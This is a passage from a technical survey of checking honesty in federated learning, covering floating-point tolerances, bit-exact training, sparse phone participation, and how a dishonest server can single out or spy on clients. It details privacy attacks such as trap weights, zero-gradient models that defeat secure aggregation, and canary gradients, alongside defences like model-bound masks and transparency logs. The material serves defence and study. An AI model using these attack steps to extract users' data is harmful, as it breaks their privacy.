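A tolerance based on theory alone was much weaker. When a computer adds n numbers, the rounding error relative to the sum of their absolute values can reach about

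(n − 1) · u

where u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸, for 32-bit numbers. For 4,096 numbers this allows an error of 0.00024. Rounding errors mostly cancel, however, and a statistical bound of about 4u√(n − 1) gives 0.000015, a sixteenth as much. With the worst-case bound as the tolerance, up to 58.6% of attacks on the language model BERT-large succeeded. The statistical bound stopped them all for BERT-large but still let through up to 2.4% for Qwen3-8B.

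The tolerance is harder to set for training because the error changes as the weights change. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* treats the choice as a trade-off, since the tolerance must be large enough to accept the share of honest steps the verifier wants but small enough to keep the share of fakes that pass within the verifier's limit. There may be no tolerance that meets both requirements. Nobody knows how to calculate the best value for a given step, and a fixed tolerance will be too loose for some steps.

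Allowing many steps between comparisons makes this worse. One published attack is based on an assumed tolerance of 0.1 over 100 steps, which lets the weights differ by up to a tenth of the distance between two independently trained models.

The paper suggests scaling the tolerance to the length of the update, so that the difference between the logged and replayed updates must be smaller than either update. This stopped every attack known at the time. But a logged update can pass while pointing almost 60 degrees away from the replayed one, so the rule is better suited to a verifier looking for completely fabricated training than to a client worried about subtle changes.

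### What fits inside the tolerance

Suppose a verifier could replay a federated round and accepted weights within a distance of 10⁻⁶ of its own result. In one round, the server could move a single weight by a millionth, or a million weights by a billionth each. If the server pushed in the same direction every round and honest training undid none of the change, it could move the model by 0.003 over 3,000 rounds.

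Trap weights need far more than that. Take a layer with 1,000 neurons and 3,072 inputs, whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.02. Shrinking the positive half of them by 1%, the mildest setting that worked on ImageNet, moves the model by

0.01 × 0.02 × √1,536,000 ≈ 0.25

At 10⁻⁶ per round, this would take about 250,000 rounds. The actual number would be higher, because the attack has to balance each row precisely as well as shrink the positive weights.

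Other manipulations change the model even more. Boenisch and colleagues sketched one that helps the server recover data despite clipping and noise. The server adds an extra class to the model's output, then sets a few of the weights leading to that class to one and the rest to zero. A few neurons then produce gradients large enough to stand out from the noise, while the total gradient stays below the clipping limit. If 100 weights go from near zero to one, the model moves by about 10, which is ten million times the tolerance.

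These manipulations are too large to be mistaken for hardware noise, so replaying the training would reveal them, but nobody has the data needed to replay it.

A loose tolerance could still make a slow attack feasible. If the verifier had to accept a distance of 10⁻³ to allow for unfamiliar hardware, the shift of 0.25 would take only 250 rounds. Checking each round against the one before would not reveal the attack, because each change would be within the tolerance. Comparing the model with a replay of training from the start would not help much either, since honest differences also grow over many rounds. The reliable solution is to make the results agree exactly.

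### Making the results identical

#### Fixing the order

Most machine learning toolkits have a deterministic mode that makes repeated runs on one machine agree. This mode can add little overhead; Rhyner and colleagues cite 2% for NVIDIA's training software Megatron Core. However, agreement on one machine does not guarantee agreement with another machine, or even with different software on the same machine. Yang and Deng (2026) point out in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* that two deterministic versions of the same GPU program can still give results that differ at the bit level. They worked out how NVIDIA's closed-source matrix library, cuBLAS, does its arithmetic, and rebuilt it so that the results matched. They also wrote a checker that decides whether two compiled GPU programs will always give identical results.

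The company Gensyn takes a more general approach with RepOps, a library that performs every sum in the same order on all supported hardware. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes how RepOps multiplies matrices. Each entry of the result is a separate sum, so the GPU can compute many entries at once in any order. Within an entry, one thread adds the products from first to last. This gives up some parallelism, so multiplying large matrices takes about 35% longer on one NVIDIA GPU and 60% to 70% longer on another.

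Donaghy and colleagues, also at Gensyn, used a later version to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. They turned off fused instructions, replaced numbers very close to zero with zero everywhere, and calculated each random number directly from the seed and that number's position in the sequence. They also fixed the order in which the 48 GPUs combined their gradients. Anyone can now repeat a training step on a single machine and check that every bit matches. But ordinary software would have trained the same design five to seven times as fast.

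The audit also depends on something that federated learning rules out, since Gensyn published all the training data.

#### Recording how numbers were rounded

Srivastava and colleagues let each party keep its own order of addition. Both parties train in 64-bit arithmetic and round to 32 bits after each layer, which usually removes the differences between their results. A difference remains when the two results lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

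Suppose the trainer and the auditor both round to one decimal place. The trainer gets 0.2500001 and rounds up to 0.3, while the auditor gets 0.2499999 and rounds down to 0.2. To prevent this mismatch, the trainer records "up" and the auditor copies it. But copying every decision would cause new errors. If the trainer gets 0.3000001 and the auditor gets 0.2999999, the trainer should round down to 0.3 and the auditor should round up to 0.3. An auditor that copied "down" would get 0.2. The trainer therefore records a direction only when its result is far enough from the rounded value, and otherwise tells the auditor to ignore the entry.

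The method gave identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU, both for training ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and for fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights. Its main drawback is the size of the log, which takes 96 megabytes per step for ResNet-50 even when compressed. Training for 100 passes over CIFAR-10, about 78,000 steps, would need about 7.5 terabytes. The auditor uses almost none of the log, correcting only about 25 numbers per step. Arun and colleagues object that hardware differences are not guaranteed to stay within the extra digits.

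A dishonest trainer could also choose the roundings. With 25 borderline numbers, it could pick from 2²⁵, or about 34 million, versions of a step. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this is too little freedom to plant a chosen backdoor, because every version uses the agreed data and differs only in its rounding. They found that hardware differences change a model less than reordering its data does. This is only partly reassuring, because Shumailov and colleagues did damage by choosing the order. What a trainer could achieve through rounding alone is still an open question.

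#### Sums that need no rounding

Whole numbers avoid the problem, because adding them in any order gives the same total as long as the computer has room for it. Rhyner and colleagues apply this to a 4-bit format in which every value is a small whole number multiplied by a shared power of two. A 32-bit floating-point number can hold every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. If the products in a sum are whole numbers a_k·b_k in a common unit, and

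Σ |a_k · b_k| < 2²⁴

then no partial sum needs rounding, whatever the order. On web text, 99.2% of matrix results needed no more than these 24 bits. The software tests for this as it runs and uses a slower exact method where the test fails or is unlikely to pass. Over 200 steps, AMD and NVIDIA processors produced the same Qwen3-8B weights to the last bit.

The costs of these methods are hard to compare directly, because each team measured against different software.

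| Method | Where results match | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded rounding | Three NVIDIA GPU types | 20% to 40% more time for the trainer, 30% to 70% for the auditor |
| RepOps in 2025, Llama with 1 billion weights | NVIDIA GPUs | 67% more time on an A100, 374% on a T4 |
| RepOps in 2026, Open-1B | NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, x86 and ARM processors | 5.2 to 6.8 times as long |
| Exact sums in 4-bit training | AMD and NVIDIA GPUs | 11.8% to 60.5% more time with large inputs, up to 77.3% with small ones |

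#### Settling a dispute between two trainers

If the same training gives exactly the same result on different hardware, a customer can check the training with a method Arun and colleagues call refereed delegation. The customer pays two companies to train the same model. If their results differ, a referee with little computing power finds out which is wrong.

Suppose the training has 8,000 steps. Each company sends digital fingerprints of 20 checkpoints, 400 steps apart, and the referee finds the first checkpoint where the fingerprints differ. The companies repeat the 400 steps before that checkpoint and send 20 more fingerprints, 20 steps apart. They narrow the disagreement to a single step in a third exchange, then send fingerprints of the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step. The referee recomputes only the first operation on which they disagree. Each company repeats about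 5% of its training.

The referee will accept the correct result if at least one company is honest. Unless their GPUs do arithmetic identically, two honest companies with different GPUs would disagree almost at once, and the referee would rule against one of them because of a rounding error.

Both companies also need the training data. A hospital could avoid sharing its records with a second organisation by running its local training on two of its own machines. But the referee might have to recompute the operation that reads those records, so the hospital would have to trust the referee.

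### Phones and the server's own arithmetic

Phones vary much more than the machines in a data centre. They have processors from many manufacturers, and their operating systems and software libraries differ in age. RepOps supports ARM processors and Apple GPUs, which many phones use, but Donaghy and colleagues do not list the graphics chips or AI accelerators of Android phones among the supported hardware. They handle incompatible chips by making every device copy the behaviour of the least capable one. If that slowed phones as much as it slowed data-centre GPUs, a five-minute training session would take about half an hour, and more phones would drop out before finishing.

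Checking how the server combined the phones' updates into the global model does not require knowing which chips produced them. Two phones training on the same messages might return slightly different updates, but each update is an input to the server's calculation. Nobody else could replay a phone's local training in any case, because nobody else has its data.

The server's part is much simpler than training. The server adds the updates, divides by their number and applies the result to the old weights. The sum is the only step where order matters, and clients can make it exact by converting their updates to whole numbers first. Suppose each client clips its update to a length of 1, so that no entry is larger than 1, and expresses every entry in units of 1/65,536. An entry of 0.25 becomes 16,384. Even if all 6,500 clients in a cohort returned the largest possible value, the total would be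 425,984,000, which fits in a 32-bit integer. Rounding changes each entry by less than 0.00001.

Secure aggregation needs this kind of arithmetic anyway. If a client added a mask of 100,000,000 to an update of 1 in 32-bit floating point, removing the mask would leave 0, as in the example at the start of this section. With whole numbers, the masks cancel exactly.

After adding up the clients' updates, the server performs only a few operations on each weight. If the protocol fixes the order of these operations and how to round, any computer that follows it will get the same new weights from the same total. A client with the old model, the total and the state of the server's optimiser could repeat this step and check for an exact match. Even a phone could do this for 20 million weights. Distributed differential privacy allows this check because the noise is already in the clients' updates, so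 nobody has to reveal it. If the server adds the noise, the client cannot repeat the step, because that noise has to stay secret.

An exact check of this kind would expose any weight the server changed after adding up the updates, but not a false update from a sybil, because the sum would still be correct.

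## When a client sees the model only in some rounds

To check the server's arithmetic exactly, a client needs the previous round's global model. A hospital that joins every round already has that model on disk, but a phone almost never does, because a large deployment selects each phone for only a few rounds in a whole training run.

### Why phones join so few rounds

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes the system Google built for Android phones. Phones contact the server only when they are idle, charging and on wi-fi, but tens of thousands may be available at once. The server typically picks a few hundred and tells the others when to try again. For most models, adding more phones to each round brought diminishing gains in learning speed. The system trained one next-word model for 3,000 rounds in five days, using data from 1.5 million users.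 With a few hundred phones in each round, most of those users could have taken part only about once.

Cohorts later grew, mainly because differential privacy works better when the noise is spread over more updates. Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues (2020), in *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data*, used 20,000 phones in each of 2,000 rounds. They estimated the population at 4 million phones, so each took part about ten times on average. Their scheduler lowered a phone's priority each time it took part.

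Google has since added a fixed waiting period, also for the sake of differential privacy. The noise has to hide everything a client contributes over the whole training run, and a client that returns often or quickly is harder to hide. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) gives the rule. A client remembers the last round it joined, τ, and may join round t only if

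t ≥ τ + b

where b is the minimum separation. If b is 2 or more, a client that obeys the rule never receives two consecutive models. McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, explain that each phone enforces the wait with a timer, set for example to three days. Strong privacy guarantees typically need a separation of hundreds to thousands of rounds. The rule that limits what the finished model reveals about a client therefore also stops the client from following the model's development.

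Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, published figures for individual models, all with a target of 6,500 phones per round:

| Next-word model | Rounds | Estimated phones | Timer | Shortest gap for any phone | Most participations by one phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal | 530 | 0.83 million | 48 hours | 54 rounds | 8 |
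| German, Germany | 930 | 3.24 million | 48 hours | 212 rounds | 4 |
| English, United States | 2,800 | 13 million | 48 hours | 371 rounds | 7 |
| Spanish, Spain | 1,900 | 4.21 million | 144 hours | 526 rounds | 3 |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 3,600 | 16.6 million | 144 hours | 909 rounds | 3 |

The number of phones limits how long the wait can be. With a million phones and 6,500 per round, the server runs out of eligible phones after 153 rounds, so the wait cannot be longer than that.

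Newer models follow the same pattern. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) describes a later Brazilian model that used more than 12,000 phones per round and let each take part at most twice in 2,000 rounds. In 2026, Daly and colleagues still used cohorts of 6,500 for an English model, and its privacy budget depended on how often a phone took part and how soon it returned.

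### Two views in 2,000 rounds

Suppose a population has 1,000,000 clients, and the server picks 1,000 at random in each of 2,000 rounds. A given client has a 1 in 1,000 chance of joining any one round, so

expected views = 2,000 × 0.001 = 2

chance of no views = 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 13.5%

chance of ever seeing two consecutive models ≈ 1,999 × 0.001² ≈ 0.2%

Another 27% of clients see the model exactly once. Including those who never see it, about 41% of clients never have two models to compare. Only about 2% ever receive two models within ten rounds of each other.

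After each participation, a client waits 1,000 rounds on average for the next one. Training often ends before the wait is over, so the gaps that clients experience are shorter. Clients that see the model exactly twice have an average gap of about 667 rounds.

This example assumes an honest random draw and no waiting period. A timer like Gboard's would cut the 0.2% to zero.

By contrast, if twenty hospitals join every round, each receives all 2,000 models and can compare 1,999 consecutive pairs. A hospital still cannot see the data behind the other 19 updates, but the earlier model it compares against is never more than one round old.

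### How a gap weakens each check

#### Distance between models

Honest changes add up over the rounds a client misses. With a clipping limit of 1 and plain averaging, an honest round moves the model by at most 1, while overwriting a layer in the earlier example moved it by 876. A client whose last copy is 1,000 rounds old has to allow for a distance of up to 1,000, so a model with the overwritten layer would pass the client's distance check.

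The client could set a tighter limit by assuming something about honest training. A thousand updates of length 1 would add up to a distance of about √1,000, or 32, if they pointed in unrelated directions, and 1,000 if they all pointed the same way. Real training falls somewhere in between, and the client cannot work out where from two copies of the model. Privacy noise also accumulates, although more slowly in Gboard's recent training, where noise in later rounds partly cancels earlier noise.

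#### The missing steps

A client that has only two copies of the model, from rounds far apart, cannot tell a steady change from a sudden one that later rounds partly reversed. Suppose one weight was 0.10 in the old copy and is 0.40 in the new one, ten rounds later. Each round may have added 0.03, or one round may have added 0.50 and the other nine together may have subtracted 0.20.

Even an auditor with every client's data would have to replay all the missed rounds in order, because each round's updates depend on the model that the round started from. Small differences in results caused by hardware could grow during the replay. The phone may even be unable to repeat its own earlier contribution, since Bonawitz and colleagues advise apps to delete old training examples after a set time.

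#### An ageing reference copy

The tests that compare losses and gradients under two models also suffer, and an old copy can cause both false alarms and missed attacks.

The gradient test can reject an honest model that has improved since the client last saw it. As a model improves, its errors on a client's examples usually shrink, and so do the gradients. For example, the gradients might have an average length of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 under a copy from early in training, but 0.8 and 0.3 under an honest model 1,000 rounds later. The average has fallen by 60% and the standard deviation by 40%. Both exceed the standard limits of 50% and 20%, so the client refuses the model.

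The loss test can also fail in the opposite way, by missing a manipulated model when the client has only an early copy to compare it with. One of the test's conditions is that the largest loss must be above 10 and more than ten times its old value. If the largest loss in a recent copy was 0.9, a manipulated model with a loss of 20 on one example meets this condition. If the client has only an early copy with a largest loss of 6, the same model does not meet it, because the loss would have to be above 60.

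A client could widen the gradient limits as its copy ages, but that would let an attacker make larger changes without being detected. The client also relies on the server's round numbers to know how old its copy is, so a dishonest server could exaggerate the gap to make a large change look normal. The client can roughly check the gap against its own clock. The later Brazilian model took 14 days to train for 2,000 rounds, or about ten minutes per round, so the server should not be reporting that 1,000 rounds have passed to a client that last took part a day ago.

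### How old the copies were in the experiments

The strongest published detector has been tested only on short gaps between the rounds a client joins. Carletti and colleagues recognised that a client returning after several rounds might mistake honest changes to the model for an attack, so they ran separate simulations in which 30% of the clients took part in each round. They tested the two learned manipulations, SEER and Geminio, on Tiny ImageNet.

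The detector distinguished attacks from honest models very well. Its area under the curve, which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest model, was 0.989 for SEER and 0.991 for Geminio with 10 clients, and 0.999 for both with 100 clients.

At 30% participation, however, a client would join about 60 of 200 rounds. It would wait only 3.3 rounds on average, and fewer than 3% of waits would last longer than ten. The average wait in the million-client example is 300 times as long. These simulations therefore show that the detector tolerates a few missed rounds, but they provide little evidence about gaps of several hundred.

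In these simulations, some clients first joined during an attack and used a randomly initialised model as their reference. The researchers also suggest using a standard pre-trained model. Either baseline is reasonable at the start of training, but by round 1,500 an honest model should differ from a random one even more than from an old copy.

Wang and Li's test of five trial steps needs no earlier model, so missing rounds does not affect it. Their experiment had no clients that could miss a round.

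### Attacking one client in one round

Rare participation helps a server that attacks selectively. Boenisch and colleagues describe a server that sends trap weights to one or a few chosen clients and the normal model to everyone else. The server extracts the target's data from its update and can then discard the update. The next round starts from the honest model, so other clients never receive the altered weights, and the target receives an honest model when it next takes part.

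Secure aggregation makes this harder, because the server has to isolate the target's update from the sum. If the server uses sybils to do this, it may need fewer than the size of the cohort suggests. In the system that Bonawitz and colleagues described, the computation needed for secure aggregation grew with the square of the number of clients, which limited each sum to hundreds of clients. The server therefore split larger cohorts into groups and added the groups' totals without further protection.

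Suppose a cohort of 6,500 includes a group of 200, made up of one target and 199 sybils that return zeros. The other 6,300 clients train the model as usual. If the server did this in 100 rounds of a 3,000-round training run, it would lose 20,000 of 19.5 million updates, or about 0.1%. The finished model would perform almost exactly as well as it would have with those updates.

The targeted client has the only direct evidence, the manipulated model itself, and the client's software may delete it. Google's phone software, as described in 2019, deleted its temporary files after sending an update. Unless the developers change this step, the phone probably does not keep the model for later examination.

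A discarded update or a failed round would not look suspicious either. In one set of logs from Google's system, the server rejected the upload in 22% of training sessions because it had already closed the round. The server also abandoned a round if too few phones reported in time, and restarted from the last completed model.

Waiting periods protect clients from attacks that need many updates from the same client. The attack on numerical records in *No More Guessing* took 11 rounds to recover a client's census data. In the million-client example, only about eight clients would take part that often if the server selected clients honestly. A dishonest server could call the same client repeatedly, but a timer in the client's own software would prevent this, as long as the server could not shorten the timer.

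### Keeping, publishing and sharing old models

Clients can make up for some of what they miss. Xu and colleagues give the size of a Gboard model with a 10,000-word vocabulary as 2.4 million weights, which take up 9.6 megabytes at four bytes each. For a model of this size and 2,000 rounds, the costs are roughly as follows:

| Remedy | Storage | Data transfer | What others could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
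| Each client keeps its last three global models | 29 MB per phone | None | Nothing, unless they get into the phone |
| The server publishes every round's model | 19 GB in total | 9.6 MB for each model a client downloads | The combined update of each round |
| Clients compare fingerprints of their models | 32 bytes for each round joined | Under 1 kilobyte | Which clients took part, and when |
| Clients pool their saved models | 19 GB in total | 9.6 MB for each model a client shares | The combined updates, and which clients took part |

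#### Several old copies

A phone can easily store three models of this size, and it may never receive more than three. Keeping them all mainly protects the client if one is a bad reference. If the server attacks a client twice with similar weights, the second model will look normal compared with the first, but a copy from before the attacks could reveal the change.

The client should save the global model before local training, because a locally trained copy may contain traces of the client's data that someone with access to the phone could extract.

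#### Publishing every round

Publishing each round's model shrinks the gap between the models a client can compare to one round. The client can download the model from the round before the one it received and apply the clipping limit again, which makes an overwritten layer easy to spot. Bonawitz and colleagues found that a phone's training program was about as large as the model, so downloading one extra model would increase the total download by about half.

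A phone would not need all 19 gigabytes. Researchers with more computing power could download the whole series and run slower tests, including on rounds that no suspicious client joined. A client could also check whether the model it received appears in the series. If it does not, the server sent that client a different model. This check works only if every client sees the same series.

How much publishing the models would weaken privacy depends on the noise. Anyone can subtract one published model from the next to see how the combined update changed it. According to Xu and colleagues, their differential privacy guarantee covers the whole sequence of noisy updates and every intermediate model, so publishing the sequence would not weaken it, provided the server really adds the noise. Without differential privacy, publication would give outsiders a view of the combined updates that only the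 server and a few clients had before. It would also give the company's competitors the model.

Even with a complete series, the clipping check would still miss a server that shifts everyone's weights slightly in each round.

#### Comparing notes

In the million-client example, each client sees the model in only two rounds, but together the clients hold every round's model. If enough of them agreed to share their copies, they could assemble the series without the server's help.

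Suppose 5,000 of the million clients volunteer. A typical round then includes five volunteers, who can compare fingerprints. If the server attacks one random client, the chance of hitting a volunteer is only 0.5%, but over 100 such attacks the chance of hitting at least one rises to 39%. A volunteer surrounded by sybils might find no other volunteers in its round. This would happen to only about 0.7% of volunteers in an honest round, so it would be a useful warning in itself. However, a sybil could also pose as a volunteer and confirm a false fingerprint.

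Clients that compare the models they received reveal that they took part, which can weaken differential privacy. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that some guarantees require the server to select clients at random and be the only one that knows which it picked. A client that announces its participation loses this protection. Gboard's later guarantees do not rely on random selection, so disclosing participation should weaken them less. Users who volunteered to compare models would still reveal that they use the keyboard in a certain language and that their phone was idle at a certain time. They would also need a communication channel that the server does not control.

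An auditor could avoid exposing real users by running its own phones. Ramaswamy and colleagues used 189 test devices containing made-up phrases and sentences from a public collection. The devices were always available and ignored the scheduling rules. Each would join about 1,150 of the 2,000 rounds on average. If the server selected each device independently at that rate, five devices would together receive nearly 99% of the models.

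Ignoring the waiting period would not weaken anyone else's privacy guarantee, according to Xu and colleagues. The auditor's phones would give up their own guarantee, but they would have no private data to protect. They could catch a manipulated model that the server sent to everyone, but not an attack on a single real phone. A server that recognised them could also send them unmanipulated models every time.

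## Making the server show every client the same model

An auditor's test phones help real users only if the server sends the same model to both. Secure aggregation also depends on this consistency, because the server chooses the model each client trains and can therefore influence the updates that go into the sum. Clients can check consistency without seeing anyone else's data.

### How different models defeat secure aggregation

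*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed how a server can single out one client. The server sends the target a normal model and sends every other client a model that always produces an update of zero. Suppose four clients would normally return 3, −1, 4 and 2 for some weight, and the last one is the target. Secure aggregation gives the server only the total, 8. If the first three clients return 0 instead, the total is 2, which is the target's own value.

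Such a model is easy to make if the network uses ReLU. The server sets the first layer's weights to zero and all the biases to zero or below. Every ReLU then receives a value of zero or less, where its slope is zero, so the weights get no gradient. The last layer's biases still get a gradient because that layer usually has no ReLU, but the server can ignore it. The attack also works under federated averaging, since weights that get no gradient stay the same however long the client trains.

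The server recovers the target's update in a single round, regardless of cohort size and without sybils. It can then extract data from that update as if secure aggregation did not exist, and extract more by sending the target trap weights. The attack works without breaking the cryptography because the security proofs for secure aggregation, which guarantee that the server learns nothing beyond the sum, assume that it cannot influence the updates.

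The other clients could notice this attack, because honest training almost never produces an update of all zeros. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that a client with such an update should leave the round, so that the server has too few participants to remove the masks. But the server can make the attack less obvious if it accepts a noisier result. It can send the other clients a well-trained model, which produces small gradients, and send the target a poorly trained one, whose larger gradient dominates the sum.

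A second attack, the canary gradient, is much harder to notice. Suppose the server wants to know whether the target has a particular photograph. It trains the target's model so that one neuron near the output activates only for that photograph. In everyone else's model, it sets the two weights that control this neuron to zero, so their gradients are always zero. If the sum contains a non-zero gradient for either weight, the photograph was probably in the target's batch.

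On ResNet20, a small image network, the attack was about 99% accurate for batches of up to 128 images and more than 96% accurate in the worst case. It never missed a photograph that was present, and its errors were false alarms caused by similar images. The two weights made up about 0.0007% of the model. Honest updates already contain many zeros, so the other clients are unlikely to notice two more.

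Distributed differential privacy limits the damage. Boenisch and colleagues point out that clients with zero gradients still add their share of the noise, so the total noise may be enough to protect the target. Pasquini and colleagues object that the server still knows whose data the sum describes. If the sum reveals a particular photograph, for example, the server knows that the target had it, whereas without the attack it could learn at most that someone in the cohort did.

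### Tying the masks to the model

Pasquini and colleagues also proposed a repair that needs no extra messages. Each pair of clients normally generates its mask from a shared secret. Under the repair, each client also uses the model it received to generate the mask. If two clients received different models, their masks differ and do not cancel.

Suppose two clients have the values 12 and 30 and calculate modulo 100, which means keeping only the last two digits. If both received the same model, they generate the same mask, 37:

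12 + 37 = 49

30 − 37 = −7, which becomes 93

49 + 93 = 142, which becomes 42

The server gets the correct total, 42. If the second client received a different model, its mask might be 61 instead. It then returns 30 − 61 = −31, which becomes 69, and the server gets 49 + 69 = 118, which becomes 18. The difference between the two masks has shifted the total by −24. The server doesn't know either mask, so any true total from 0 to 99 is equally likely. In a real update, this happens separately for every weight.

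*Flamingo* (2023), a secure aggregation protocol for training over many rounds, uses this defence. Each client appends a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the model to the secret before generating the mask. This adds no communication. The client only has to hash the model it already has, which should take well under a second for a model of a few megabytes.

In some protocols, each client shares masks with only a few others. The repair still works if these links connect the whole cohort, because if the server sends out different models, at least one linked pair will receive different ones and their masks won't cancel in the sum. The server could claim that everyone who received the other model had dropped out, but it would then get only the sum for the remaining clients, and the protocol requires a minimum number of them. However, Sybils could make up the rest of that group, and they hold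 the secrets they share with the target.

The hash should also cover the training program and its settings. Otherwise, in federated averaging, the server could send everyone the same weights but give every client except the target a learning rate of zero. Those clients would return updates of zero, and the masks would still cancel if they depended only on the weights.

The repair protects the target's update but does not reveal that the server has cheated. The server receives a meaningless sum and can blame a network fault. A real network fault has the same effect, because one client with a damaged download spoils the sum for everyone. Clients can avoid this by checking the download against a hash that the server has signed, which would also give them evidence of cheating if the server signed two different hashes.

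### Comparing hashes before training

Clients can instead compare hashes directly and refuse to train if they differ. Phones normally communicate only through the server, which could replace a client's hash with a different one. Pasquini and colleagues therefore have each client sign its hash. The server cannot forge the signatures as long as the clients know one another's genuine public keys.

A hash takes 32 bytes and a typical signature 64. In a cohort of 6,500, each client would download a hash and signature from each of the 6,499 others, or about 0.6 megabytes, compared with 9.6 megabytes for the Gboard model described earlier. In a group of 200, the download falls to about 19 kilobytes. A bigger problem is the extra exchange of messages, during which phones may drop out. Clients can combine this exchange with the key exchange at the start of secure aggregation, but some protocols reuse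 keys and skip the key exchange in later rounds.

The server can also withhold a hash and claim that its sender has gone offline. Clients should therefore accept only a sum of updates from clients whose signed hashes they have seen. Then the server cannot hide a client's hash and still use that client's update.

*RLSA-PFL* (Sultan, Bo and colleagues, 2025) avoids communication between clients by adding several intermediate servers, which different companies could run. The main server sends each of them a short authentication code computed from the model, and they pass it on to the clients. Each client checks the code against the model it received and compares the copies from all the intermediate servers. If any differ, it stops taking part. This works only if at least one intermediate server and two clients are honest.

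With ten intermediate servers and a model of 50,000 weights, the check took a client about 3.8 milliseconds. If the time grows in proportion to the number of weights, checking 2.4 million would take about 0.2 seconds on the same equipment. The protocol sends the codes to clients that took part in the round just finished. A system that picks new phones every round would have to send the codes to the new phones instead.

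Many secure aggregation protocols still don't check that every client receives the same model. Sultan and colleagues compared six protocols, including their own, and found that only theirs and *Flamingo* could detect inconsistent models. The 2025 survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* lists sending inconsistent models as a threat and recommends that clients verify they all received the same one.

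### Commitments, logs and blockchains

#### A signed commitment

Before it selects a cohort, the server can publish a signed hash of the model, together with the name of the training task and the round number. This commits the server to that model, because it cannot later produce a different one with the same hash. Publishing the hash before selection helps if the server cannot control which clients are selected, because it must then choose the model before it knows who will train it.

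Even with a commitment, the server can privately sign a different hash for each client. But if two clients compare their signed hashes and find that they differ, they can use the signatures to prove to anyone that the server cheated. If the hashes were unsigned, the server could deny having sent them.

*Enabling Privacy-Preserving and Publicly Auditable Federated Learning* (2024) extends the idea to all of training. The server signs the initial model, and a public record lets anyone work backwards from the final model to the initial one without seeing the individual gradients. As a simplified example, if a weight ends at 0.70 after changes of +0.10, −0.20 and +0.30, it must have started at 0.50. If the signed initial model gives that weight as 0.45, the record is false.

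#### A log with outside witnesses

A transparency log, a public, append-only record in which outsiders can detect later changes, could hold the hash of every round's model. To keep downloads small, the log combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one hash, the root, represents the entire log. With four rounds, a client checking round 3 needs only the hash of round 4 and the combined hash of rounds 1 and 2. It can calculate the root from these and its own model's hash. With 3,000 rounds, it needs at most 12 hashes, or 384 bytes.

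The server could still show different logs to different clients. To prevent this, outside organisations act as witnesses. Each one remembers the last root it signed, and signs a new one only if the new log extends the old log without changing it. Suppose there are n witnesses and a client requires k signatures. Two conflicting logs need 2k signatures between them, so at least

2k − n

witnesses must have signed both. With five witnesses and four required signatures, three witnesses would have to be dishonest. One witness can also be offline without stopping the training.

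Clients can also audit the server. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) combines protected server hardware with clients that check and sign the training history, so that the server cannot run two versions of it. In one configuration, 129 auditing clients were enough.

An append-only log of models needs two more rules. First, each round must have exactly one entry, or the server could log two models for round 57 and give different clients proofs for different entries. Second, clients must check that the entry belongs to the current round of the task they joined. Otherwise, the server could send the target client a model from round 5 and everyone else one from round 2,000. Both models would be genuine log entries, but the target's gradient would probably dominate the sum.

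Daly and colleagues describe how Google already uses transparency logs for the code that may run on its servers, which outside auditors can read without owning a participating phone. Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, propose a similar record for training, with an entry for each round that contains the resulting model or a commitment to it. One challenge they list is how auditors can detect, without breaking confidentiality, a server that shows different records to different people.

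#### A blockchain

Boenisch and colleagues suggest publishing the model itself, for example on a blockchain. A blockchain is also an append-only record, but many computers keep copies and agree on each new entry. Clients have to trust that enough of these computers are honest, usually more than half or more than two thirds. A client must also get the latest entries from somewhere other than the training server, or check that the blockchain's computers approved them.

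Storing several megabytes of model data on a blockchain every round would be expensive, so *Fantastyc* (2024) keeps the models on separate storage computers. Several servers sign each model's hash, and clients receive a proof that the model is available and intact.

The table compares these methods. The download sizes assume a 32-byte hash and 64-byte signatures, and exclude the model.

| Method | Who must be honest | What a device downloads | How a split view comes to light |
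|---|---|---|---|
| Masks that depend on the model | At least one other client in the sum | Nothing extra | The server gets a meaningless sum, but clients see nothing |
| Signed commitment | Two people who compare copies | About 100 bytes | Two signed hashes for the same round |
| Hash exchange | Another client that received a different model | About 100 bytes per other client | Hashes differ before training |
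| Intermediate servers | One intermediate server and two clients | A short code from each server | Codes differ before training |
| Log with five witnesses, four signatures required | At least three witnesses | Under 1 kilobyte | The second version lacks enough signatures |
| Blockchain | Usually more than half or two thirds of its computers | A hash and a proof | The model does not match the round's only entry |

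A phone could use both a log and masks that depend on the model. The masks would protect its update even if the witnesses failed, and the log would provide evidence of cheating.

### Several servers and hidden weights

Some recent systems divide the server's work among several operators. In *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025), three servers each calculate the new global model, exchange hashes of it and stop if any hash differs. *PRoVeFL* (2026), designed for institutions such as hospitals and banks, uses two or more servers and requires at least one to be honest. Its threat model includes servers that send clients incorrect global models. In such systems, a client could ask every server for the hash and train only if they all match the hash of the model it received.

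*NOMAI* (Sun, Sadia and Roy Chowdhury, 2026) describes a way to check that the server uses the same weights for every client without letting any client see them, since the server's owner may want to keep them secret. The system divides the clients into committees that jointly calculate the gradients. The server splits the weights into shares, which reveal nothing unless enough committee members combine them, and gives each committee a set. The check is needed because a dishonest server could give different committees shares of different weights.

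To detect this, one committee subtracts the first committee's weights from those of each of the others. It multiplies each difference by a public random number and adds the results, working only with shares throughout. For a single weight with the values 5, 5 and 8 in three committees, the differences are 0 and 3. With random numbers 7 and 4, the total is

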